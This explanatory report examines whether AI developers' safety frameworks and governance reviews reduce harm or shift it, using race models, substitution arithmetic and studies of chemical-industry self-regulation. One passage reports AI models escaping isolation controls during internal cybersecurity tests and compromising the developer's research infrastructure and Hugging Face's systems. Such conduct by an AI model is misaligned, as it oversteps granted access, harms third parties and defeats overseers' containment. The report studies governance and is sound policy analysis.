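# Do AI developers' safety frameworks and governance reviews reduce harm or shift it elsewhere?

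## What the frameworks and reviews are, and what counts as reducing harm

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers or frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks for users. The best-known developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all accept that such models could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems, and that people could lose control of the models. Since 2023, these three and several others have written their own rules for handling those dangers, and legislators have begun to turn parts of the rules into law.

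The loosest of these rules are broad safety principles. OpenAI (2026) lists five in its public policy agenda, beginning with "Democratization". Such a principle may guide staff, but it includes no test for compliance and no consequence for a breach, so an outsider can rarely show that the company has broken it.

A safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying, testing and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The bodies that apply the policy carry out governance reviews. They include internal committees that read the test results, boards that can overrule managers, and, at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that executives must brief on the company's risk assessments.

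### One model's path through a framework

Suppose a developer has trained a new model, Heron, and wants to sell access to it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the steps in enough detail for the developer to adopt them.

Staff begin with automated tests of Heron's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. They test a variant that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of Heron. They treat the results as a minimum, since better tools and prompts may later reveal more ability.

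They then compare the scores with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from a model, such as a filter on dangerous requests, a limit on who gets access, or protection against theft of the model's parameters. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each field. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole process through laboratory equipment without human intervention.

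If Heron's scores point to the High threshold in biology, staff write them up in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments. The group can decide whether Heron has crossed the threshold, or it can order a slower investigation first, perhaps with outside experts or in a working laboratory.

If Heron has crossed a capability threshold, an if-then commitment applies. This is a promise that stated safeguards will be in place if a model reaches that threshold. Staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways a catastrophe could happen, the safeguard against each one, the evidence that it works and the risk that remains. The committee may recommend release, call for more testing of the safeguards, or propose tighter conditions. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to release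 Heron or hold it. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

So the review is advisory until it reaches the board. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members for one-year terms and may decide without the group. The document states that the group cannot "filibuster". An obvious objection to this design is that the person who makes the decision is also responsible for revenue, though OpenAI could argue that one accountable person should be responsible for the decision. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than a hundred experts, found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

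If Heron had reached Critical, a stricter rule would have applied. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model until the required safeguards are ready. A real model, OpenAI's Astra, has since reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes how the company came to judge that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, as Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

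OpenAI's framework also has an escape clause, a provision that lets a company relax its commitments if competitors do not match them. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it judges that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival. The clause is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, including rivals' models. If three products on the market already give a novice the same help, a fourth adds little, but each of the four companies can make this argument about the other three.

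Not every framework would take Heron along this path. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve published frameworks, eight of which include conditions for halting development. Anthropic began the practice and has moved furthest from it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, drops the earlier unconditional promise to pause and separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy's main instrument is the risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess the overall risk from its models and explain its reasons for proceeding. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the argument for proceeding relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must approve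 it too.

### From voluntary pledges to law

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their systems for dangerous abilities before release and to protect model parameters from theft. The commitments set no thresholds, so they did not specify what a company would do if a test found such abilities.

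Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. ARC Evals, now called METR, had helped write it and published the general idea behind it a few days later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, a 2024 submission to the US standards agency. OpenAI published a trial version of its own framework that December. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

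Legislators then adopted the idea of safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that includes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act came into force in 2024, and a Code of Practice to help companies comply with it followed in 2025. Companies that sign the Code agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one above any the model has reached. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* groups New York's RAISE Act with Senate Bill 315 in Illinois. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the voluntary frameworks provided a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules.

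Voluntary and legal documents now exist side by side. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet both Californian and European requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own practice. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess in detail how the new laws would affect company practice or harm.

### From a promise to less harm

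A framework or review reduces harm if total harm, across all companies and everyone affected and over time, is lower than it would have been without it. Companies mostly measure only the risk from their own models, within the categories they have chosen to track. They also use different thresholds for how large a harm must be to count. The Preparedness Framework concerns events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, following the legal definitions, includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A cyberattack that killed two hundred people would count under the second document but not the first. Neither document covers sexual images made without the subject's consent, and Bengio and colleagues note that frameworks in general give such harms less emphasis.

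A published framework reduces total harm through a chain of causes. The company's written promise has to change what it does, for example by getting it to run a test it would have skipped, delay a launch, or pay for a filter. The filter then has to work against people who are trying to get around it, and less harm has to happen in the world as a result.

The chain can break at any link, and evidence for one link does not establish the next. Companies may not keep the promise; Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They may keep it but do only what they would have done anyway to please customers or avoid lawsuits, in which case the framework did not cause the conduct. They may install the safeguard and find that users can defeat it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. Or the safeguard may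 work perfectly while the people it turns away get the same help elsewhere. An audit that finds a company in full compliance leaves the last two links untested. A laboratory test showing that a filter blocks 95 percent of attacks is good evidence about the filter, but not about whether the company would have built it without the policy or where the blocked users went.

When the first frameworks appeared, there was no direct evidence for the last links. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 2024 that no empirical studies had examined whether the promised measures prevent catastrophic risks. It still called the frameworks a net benefit, partly because a promise to pause is expensive to keep and so gives some sign of sincerity. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was uncertain how effective the frameworks are, and listed how far safeguards reduce risk in real conditions as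 one of the gaps in the evidence.

Frameworks can also affect harm indirectly, through politics. If GovAI is right that they served as a foundation for legislation, a policy that did little at the company that wrote it may still have changed how its rivals behaved. But the Federation of American Scientists warned that companies that appear careful may weaken the case for regulation, and that policymakers may come to rely on them too much. Both effects are plausible, and they could occur at the same time in different places.

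### Five ways harm can move

Displacement occurs when reducing harm in one place moves some or all of it to another company, group of people, time, stage of development or kind of risk, so the total does not fall by the same amount. It is usually partial, so a safeguard can move some harm elsewhere and still be worth having.

Harm can move to another company. If OpenAI closes a would-be fraudster's account, the fraudster can open one with a competitor or download an open-weight model. Anyone can copy such a model's parameters, so its developer cannot withdraw it or control its use. The substitution rate is the share of blocked use that moves to another provider. If that rate is *s*, and each diverted use does *q* times the harm it would have done at the first company, then the fraction of the harm from blocked use that disappears is 1 − *sq*. If 60 percent of blocked use moves to an equally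 harmful service, 40 percent of the harm disappears. If the same share moves to a service with no monitoring, where each misuse lasts twice as long and does twice the damage, the result is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and total harm rises.

Anthropic made a similar argument about whole companies when it rewrote its policy. It reasoned that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened. The prediction is reasonable, but it favours the company making it, which is a reason to look for figures on substitution.

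Harm can move to a later time. If a developer holds Heron back for two months and then releases it unchanged, the same misuse begins two months later. Whether the delay reduces harm depends on how people use the time. Software makers, for example, could fix the flaws that Heron can find. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training, during which it strengthened the security of its research systems and extended its monitoring. If that work closed off real dangers, the pause did more than delay harm.

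Third, a framework may shift harm from one kind of risk to another. Suppose a company moves half of its fraud investigators to biological weapons testing because its framework tracks weapons but not fraud. The tracked risk falls, but scams increase. It therefore matters which risks a framework covers, and these change over time. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework removed persuasion, on the grounds that it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and left it to usage rules and misuse investigations. A year later, the company's legal framework included "harmful manipulation" as a category, with an approach that OpenAI called exploratory.

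The harm can also fall on other people. OpenAI lists identity checks and trusted customer relationships among its possible safeguards. If only large banks and software firms pass the checks for a model that finds security flaws, they could repair their systems, and criminals could turn to small hospitals and town councils that never got access. The number of break-ins might hardly change, but the victims would be less able to cope.

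Last, harm can move from public release to internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before the public sees it. A developer that judges Heron too dangerous to sell may still use it to write code and run experiments, with wide access to the company's systems. Customers then can't misuse it, but an error or an attack by the model itself becomes more likely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment.

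AI models can cause damage well before release. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI reports that its models got round the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests, and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. They were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full abilities, which is the sort of testing a framework calls for. The harm therefore arose from a safety procedure, but it was not clearly displaced, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that holding back a public release caused the breach.

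### The counterfactual problem

Ideally, we would test whether frameworks lower total harm by comparing the world as it is with the same world without them. Researchers in fields such as medicine approximate this comparison by using large groups that differ only in the treatment, but in AI there is very little to compare.

There are few developers to compare, and those without frameworks differ from the rest in other ways. In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but not yet published a framework, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI and Minimax in China. These companies had different customers from Anthropic, worked under different laws and often released open-weight models, so a difference in harm between them and Anthropic could have had many explanations. The group without frameworks has also changed. Mistral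 had signed the EU Code by December 2025, and California's law now requires the large developers it covers to have a framework.

Comparing a company before and after it adopted a framework is also difficult, because models have become far more capable over the same years and companies tighten safeguards when capabilities rise. Heavily safeguarded models would therefore tend to be the ones involved in serious misuse even if every safeguard helped, just as patients on the strongest drugs are often the sickest.

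The disasters that frameworks mainly aim to prevent are also rare, perhaps so rare that none will occur with or without them. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe were 1 percent a year without frameworks and 0.5 percent with them. The chance of going ten years without a catastrophe would then be about 90 percent without frameworks and 95 percent with them. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that frameworks reduce risk, even though in this example they had halved it.

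Much of the evidence that might help is in private records of launches that committees stopped, thresholds that managers argued over, and safeguards that engineers cut to meet deadlines. Bengio and colleagues attribute the shortage of outside assessments partly to scarce public information and the lack of standardised external audits. Anthropic promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees but gives the public an edited version, partly to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. Those reasons are fair, but outside researchers can then study only the cases a company chose to disclose or could not hide.

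Events smaller than a catastrophe happen often enough to study. Researchers can count successful attacks on a filter, compare a company's launch dates with its stated rules, or follow what users do after a refusal. They then have to infer catastrophic risk from these observations, and the inference is weakest where the smaller events least resemble a catastrophe. For example, seeing a person give up on a scam after one refusal may not help researchers predict how a group that has spent two years trying to make a weapon would respond.

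## Theory of one company holding back in a race

When one developer holds back, total harm depends partly on how its rivals respond. Researchers have studied this with models of races, in which several developers compete for a prize and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. These models can help identify which facts about the industry would make one company's caution worthwhile or futile. They can't be used to estimate how much harm a real safety framework prevents, because researchers choose most of the numbers themselves.

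### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. A less capable team can therefore beat a more capable one by taking fewer precautions.

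After that, only the winner's precautions matter. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the project has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, and they regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster when *e* is 1.

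Suppose there are *n* teams, and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the safety level, because the prize only exists if the project succeeds. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/*n*, since the team wins one time in *n* and then faces the extra risk. The gain and the loss are equal at a safety level of μ/(*en*), or at total safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero at total safety.

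The formulas change when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by (*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. Any more caution would tempt the second team to undercut it. The equations hold when worked through from the paper's assumptions, and with μ set to 1 they give these chances of disaster:

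| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for far more than risk-taking. A larger field then makes the winner more likely to be a very capable team that has no need to take risks. The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions.

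Armstrong and colleagues let every team adjust freely to the others. They don't consider a team that binds itself in advance, as a company does with a pause commitment, but we can work out that case from their rules. In the first row of the table, two ignorant teams each choose a safety level of 0.5. If team A instead publicly binds itself to total safety and team B chooses a safety level of *x*, B wins with probability 1 − *x*²/2. Its expected payoff is then *x* − *x*³/2, which is highest when *x* is about 0.82. With A holding back, B can be more careful and still probably win, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to about 12 percent.

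Team A also gains, with its expected payoff rising from 0.25 to 0.33. But A could then get about 0.43 by secretly lowering its own safety level to 0.7. The promise therefore works only if B believes it and A can't easily get out of it. A policy that a company can rewrite at any time meets neither condition very well.

### When the users move instead

The race model concerns accidents at the winning company. For misuse of products already on sale, the effect of one company holding back depends on the substitution rate and on how much harm each diverted use does elsewhere.

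Suppose company A withholds a use that causes harm *h*A per unit at A and *h*B per unit at company B. If a share *s* of that use moves to B, total harm changes by *s* × *h*B − *h*A for each unit withheld. With *h*A at 1 and *h*B at 2, as in the earlier example of a service with no monitoring, harm rises by 0.2 if 60 percent of the use moves and falls by 0.4 if 30 percent does. The break-even share is *h*A/*h*B, or 50 percent in this example. If each use did four times as much harm at B as at A, withholding it would increase total harm once more than a quarter of the use moved.

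The *s* in this formula is the rate for harmful use, which may differ a lot from the rate for all customers. Someone who asked a dangerous question out of curiosity may give up after a refusal, while someone planning a crime will probably keep looking. If a company measured how many of its blocked users left for a competitor without separating these groups, it could get the sign of the answer wrong.

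The formula also leaves out benefits. If each unit of withheld use was worth 0.6 to legitimate users at either company, then at a substitution rate of 30 percent the restriction avoids 0.4 units of harm but loses 0.42 units of benefit, a slight net loss. The formula also treats both companies as fixed. If B spends the revenue from its new customers on training a stronger model sooner, A's restraint has also sped up the race. If B is instead shamed into installing the same filter, *h*B falls. At an *h*B of 0.5, total harm would halve even if every blocked user moved to B.

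### Why rivals might follow

That last possibility is the basis of the argument for a "race to the top". Supporters of the first scaling policies hoped that one leading developer could show that a company can test for dangerous abilities, pay for safeguards and still sell a competitive product. Rivals would copy that developer to keep the goodwill of customers, staff and regulators, and legislators would then have a working rule to adopt. Supporters also expected more people to agree to conditional promises than to an immediate halt, because someone who thinks dangerous abilities are decades away gives up little by promising to stop if they appear.

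In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, argue that companies in most industries have selfish reasons to make safe products, because customers pay more for them and accidents bring lawsuits, regulation and a bad reputation. Drug companies, like AI developers, profit from being early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and the market make drug companies bear more of the cost of failure.

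Askell and colleagues consider these pressures weaker in AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, and many of the victims are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent, which harm the person shown but not the developer. Askell and colleagues therefore describe responsible development as a collective action problem. All the companies may prefer that everyone be careful, while each expects to gain by being a little less careful than the rest.

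According to Askell and colleagues, companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust each other, gain a lot from mutual caution and would all suffer badly without it. It also helps if a company loses little when it is careful and others are not, and gains little by cheating. Safety frameworks could change some of these conditions. For instance, published test results may build trust. An escape clause limits what a careful company stands to lose, but it also makes its promise less convincing to the rivals who are meant to respond.

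Being first may also matter less than developers fear. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers in many markets do better than pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' mistakes. They add that a weak first-mover advantage would reduce the pressure to cut corners. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model when companies release AI. In their model, a strong first-mover advantage leads companies to release too early, especially if their technologies are similar. Under other conditions, companies wait for a rival to go first and learn from the results, and some wait longer than is good for society.

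Fear of a shared disaster can restrain rivals too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose from moment to moment how fast to develop AI, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint is not when the firms start level. If the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is, with the leader pausing until safety or its rival catches up. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A credible public commitment would probably be most useful in that middle range, because it could change those expectations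 without changing either firm's profits.

Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their strongest models. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Internal deployment creates this kind of delay, so a framework that covers only public releases would leave a rival unable to see the most important part of the race.

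Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge made matters worse, which appears to contradict this result, but in their model teams learn about each other's ability before making a single choice, whereas here firms observe each other's conduct and can respond to it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model in which even this kind of openness has drawbacks. A firm that stops there can't restart. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does, and if news of a stop travels too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster. Faster news usually helps, but it also makes waiting for the other firm to stop first more attractive. When the firms trust each other only moderately, a small improvement in monitoring can eliminate the outcome in which both stop early, and only a larger improvement restores it.

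These results all assume decision-makers who weigh the danger carefully, and an experiment with human players gives some reason to doubt that. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and the maximum risk differed across three groups. Players' position in the race explained their unsafe choices better than the level of risk or their own attitude to risk did. The risk was private, though, so the experiment didn't test how people react to a catastrophe that would ruin everyone. People in a short game also don't have boards, lawyers or years to deliberate. Still, if managers behave similarly, a company that pauses may become more tempted to cut corners as it falls behind, while the rivals it no longer threatens may become less tempted.

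### Why the promise might not last

A framework can't influence rivals if the company abandons it under pressure. Gallagher recalls in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that scaling policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that training a leading model costs so much that a developer depends on investors and computing suppliers, who expect a return and will not tolerate promises that seriously reduce it. A company founded by people who care about safety faces the same pressure, because it will lose its place at the frontier if these backers take their money elsewhere.

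Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, and thinks events in 2026 confirmed the prediction. In the clearest case, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause commitment, partly because competitors had made no equivalent promise.

That supports Hermle and Leicht's theory, but their reasoning is much stronger for some commitments than for others. A filter that reassures corporate customers may pay for itself, and no investor would object to it. Investors would have more reason to object to a six-month pause when a model is already finished. But they have sometimes accepted less than the highest possible return, as when they put billions of dollars into OpenAI while it still capped their profits. It would be strong evidence against the theory if a company kept a promise at a large and visible cost and still raised money on normal terms.

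Gallagher also objects to the hope that voluntary practice will develop into good law. The California, New York and EU rules give legal weight to the companies' frameworks but let the companies decide most of the contents and check their own compliance. On this view, legislators who drew on the industry's experience also adopted its preferences.

Even a promise that a company keeps may achieve little on its own. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the careful team did a lot of good because only the winner could cause a disaster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that every developer adds to a shared risk. In Gan's model, three equal labs divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The sooner a lab builds AI that surpasses top human experts, the more likely it is to win a commercial prize. In the main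 scenario, each lab uses half its computing power for capability research, the transition to such AI takes 18 months, and the chance of a catastrophe along the way is 75 percent.

The labs go so fast because each one counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates but bears the whole loss from arriving later, including the odds it gives up to its rivals. Delay gives safety research time to catch up, but with Gan's figures, a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the accumulated hazard (the monthly risks added up over the transition) by at least 0.083. Three labs deciding together would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025.

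If one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three almost stop, it falls to 6 percent. One lab's restraint thus achieves 27 percent of the reduction that restraint by all three would. With a milder limit, where one lab cuts its capability research to 10 percent of its computing power, it achieves 30 percent of the benefit of applying the same limit to all three.

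A fall of 18 percentage points would be very large if it were real, so Gan's result does not imply that restraint is useless. But the result depends on the starting figure of 75 percent, which comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21. Gan also assumed that labs devote half of their computing power to research and set the strength of competition to produce that figure, so the model is not evidence that real labs race this hard. The direction of the rivals' response also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with what each lab would earn anyway, a modest slowdown by one lab leads the others to speed up.

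More competitors probably make restraint harder. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence. As the industry splits into more firms, the firms move resources from safety to speed. Past a critical number, they keep racing even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices can improve welfare in some of these conditions.

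A developer with a long lead has more room to hold back. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of two rival countries, puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 80 percent if both race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces it to 29 percent, close to the 27 percent from a joint pause of the same length. But if the leader pauses alone for more than 12 months, the follower overtakes it, so only a joint pause can safely continue. These figures assume that the danger ends for everyone once the first country completes the transition. A 24-month joint pause reduces the risk to 7 percent under that assumption, but the risk is 79 percent if the follower's own transition remains dangerous.

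### Safety gains spent on speed

People sometimes respond to a protective measure by taking more risk, which offsets part of the benefit. Developers could do the same with better safeguards, and Gan calculates how much of the benefit might be lost.

If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But each month of delay would then remove less danger, so the labs would have less reason to wait. They raise the share of computing power devoted to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. The labs also race faster if each must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent. They take computing power away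 from customers and raise their research share to 75 percent, and the risk is 54 percent. Under a common rule on research, the same safety share would reduce the risk to about 4 percent.

The offset in this model is partial, and safety work remains well worth doing. The offset could be larger in practice if developers overestimate their safeguards, which the labs in Gan's model never do. Suppose an AI model would cause 100 units of harm a year without a filter. Its developer believes a new filter stops 90 percent of misuse, so it opens the model to three times as many users and expects 30 units of harm. If the filter really stops only half, the model causes 150 units, more than it would have caused with no filter and the original number of users.

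If-then commitments make this possibility hard to avoid, because they let a company go ahead once a safeguard is in place. That is reasonable if the safeguard works as well as the company thinks, but if it doesn't, the framework may have allowed a release that the company would have been too nervous to make without the safeguard.

### Which assumptions can be checked

Much of the disagreement is about whether danger comes from the first developer to reach some level of capability or from every developer that reaches it. The danger of misuse clearly comes from every developer with a product on sale, and investigators can count cases at each company. Nobody can observe in advance which is true for loss of control of a very advanced system, so experts have to argue from theory and from smaller failures.

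The reward for being early is easier to measure. In Gan's main scenario, a lab one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are tied. Researchers could compare figures like these with the customers and revenue that companies lose when they launch late. The comparison would be imperfect, because today's customers can switch easily and the final prize might be much harder to win back.

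Researchers can also record when each company adopts a practice. If rivals install a filter soon after one company does, the timing fits a race to the top, but the companies may all be responding to the same law or the same large customer. A costly practice that spreads before any law requires it would be better evidence of such a race than another published policy.

Estimating the substitution rate requires records from both companies. Company A knows which accounts it closed and company B knows which accounts are new, but neither can normally match the two sets. Downloads of open-weight models are even harder to trace. Researchers would also need to know the harm per use at each company, and a company that looks less for misuse will report less of it.

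The offset from faster development may be the hardest to measure. Companies know how they divide their computing power and how a new safeguard changed their launch plans, but they rarely publish either. An outsider who sees a better filter followed by an earlier release can't tell whether the filter led to the earlier date or the model was simply ready. Launch memos from before and after the filter would help, particularly if they recorded the date managers had planned for a release without it.

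## Studies of self-regulation, ethics codes and auditors in other fields

Models of AI developers racing each other depend on assumptions about how far companies will keep their promises, and older industries provide some evidence on this. Chemical companies, factories in India and nuclear operators all worked under safety schemes in which outsiders struggled to tell careful firms from careless ones. For the chemical companies and the Indian factories, researchers could compare hundreds of sites and measure the harm directly, which nobody has managed for frontier AI.

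### Responsible Care and toxic pollution

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so the disaster damaged the reputation of all of them. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, started a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each firm is therefore tempted to leave the effort to the others.

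King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe a programme with six codes and more than 100 management practices. The codes covered members' practices but not their results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose how much and how, so it could phase out a toxic solvent or simply use less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the association that ran the programme called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

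US law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals each year. King and Lenox used the 1987 to 1996 reports from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical firms. Between 130 and 160 of the firms belonged to the programme, and they owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored each firm by how far its plants' emissions were above or below the predictions.

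Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, perhaps because firms with poor records gain most from a respectable label. After 1990 their scores improved more slowly than those of non-members, by 0.045 a year on a scale where firms typically differed by 0.8. In a separate analysis of total emissions, non-members cut their pollution about 11 percentage points a year faster than before the programme, while members cut theirs less than 2 points faster.

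Those gaps might reflect lasting differences between the two groups of firms. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, with a plausible range from about −0.15 to +0.01 a year. Any benefit is therefore likely to be very small, but the result doesn't establish that the programme did harm. The comparison depends on the small number of firms that joined or left after 1990.

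The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made Responsible Care look like a success. Lenox attributed the fall to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the same article, the industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification.

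King and Lenox also suggest the programme might have shifted public attention to the firms that stayed out. If those firms cleaned up as a result, comparing members with them would understate the programme's benefit. King and Lenox also planned to study whether members had sent more of their waste to other companies.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for firms choosing whether to join Responsible Care by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant whose pollution they were measuring. For example, if local politicians force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has already done some of the work that Responsible Care requires. Joining now costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. If it does, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member plant, though nothing has changed there. The researchers compared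 many such plants with similar plants outside the programme to estimate the effect of membership itself.

They found no average reduction in pollution per employee in 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 percent higher than it would have been outside the programme. The two economists later enlarged the sample to 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, equal to about four years of the average decline across all plants.

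This method fails if a firm's plants affect each other. If Dow applied lessons from New Jersey in Louisiana, the researchers would wrongly credit Responsible Care with the improvement. They would wrongly blame the programme for pollution that Dow had shifted between its own plants if the company paid for New Jersey by spending less on Louisiana. They ran statistical tests for such problems, but tests of this kind can miss them.

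Results for other voluntary programmes are mixed. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list studies that found such schemes quite effective at reducing pollution and others that found them useless or worse. The Responsible Care result is most relevant to AI safety frameworks with the same weaknesses: the company sets its own targets, judges its own compliance and faces no penalty from its peers. But the better frameworks are more specific than the chemical codes, so a developer that promises to test whether its models help with biological weapons can't substitute an unrelated improvement, such as using less paper, for those tests.

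### Why accidents fell when pollution didn't

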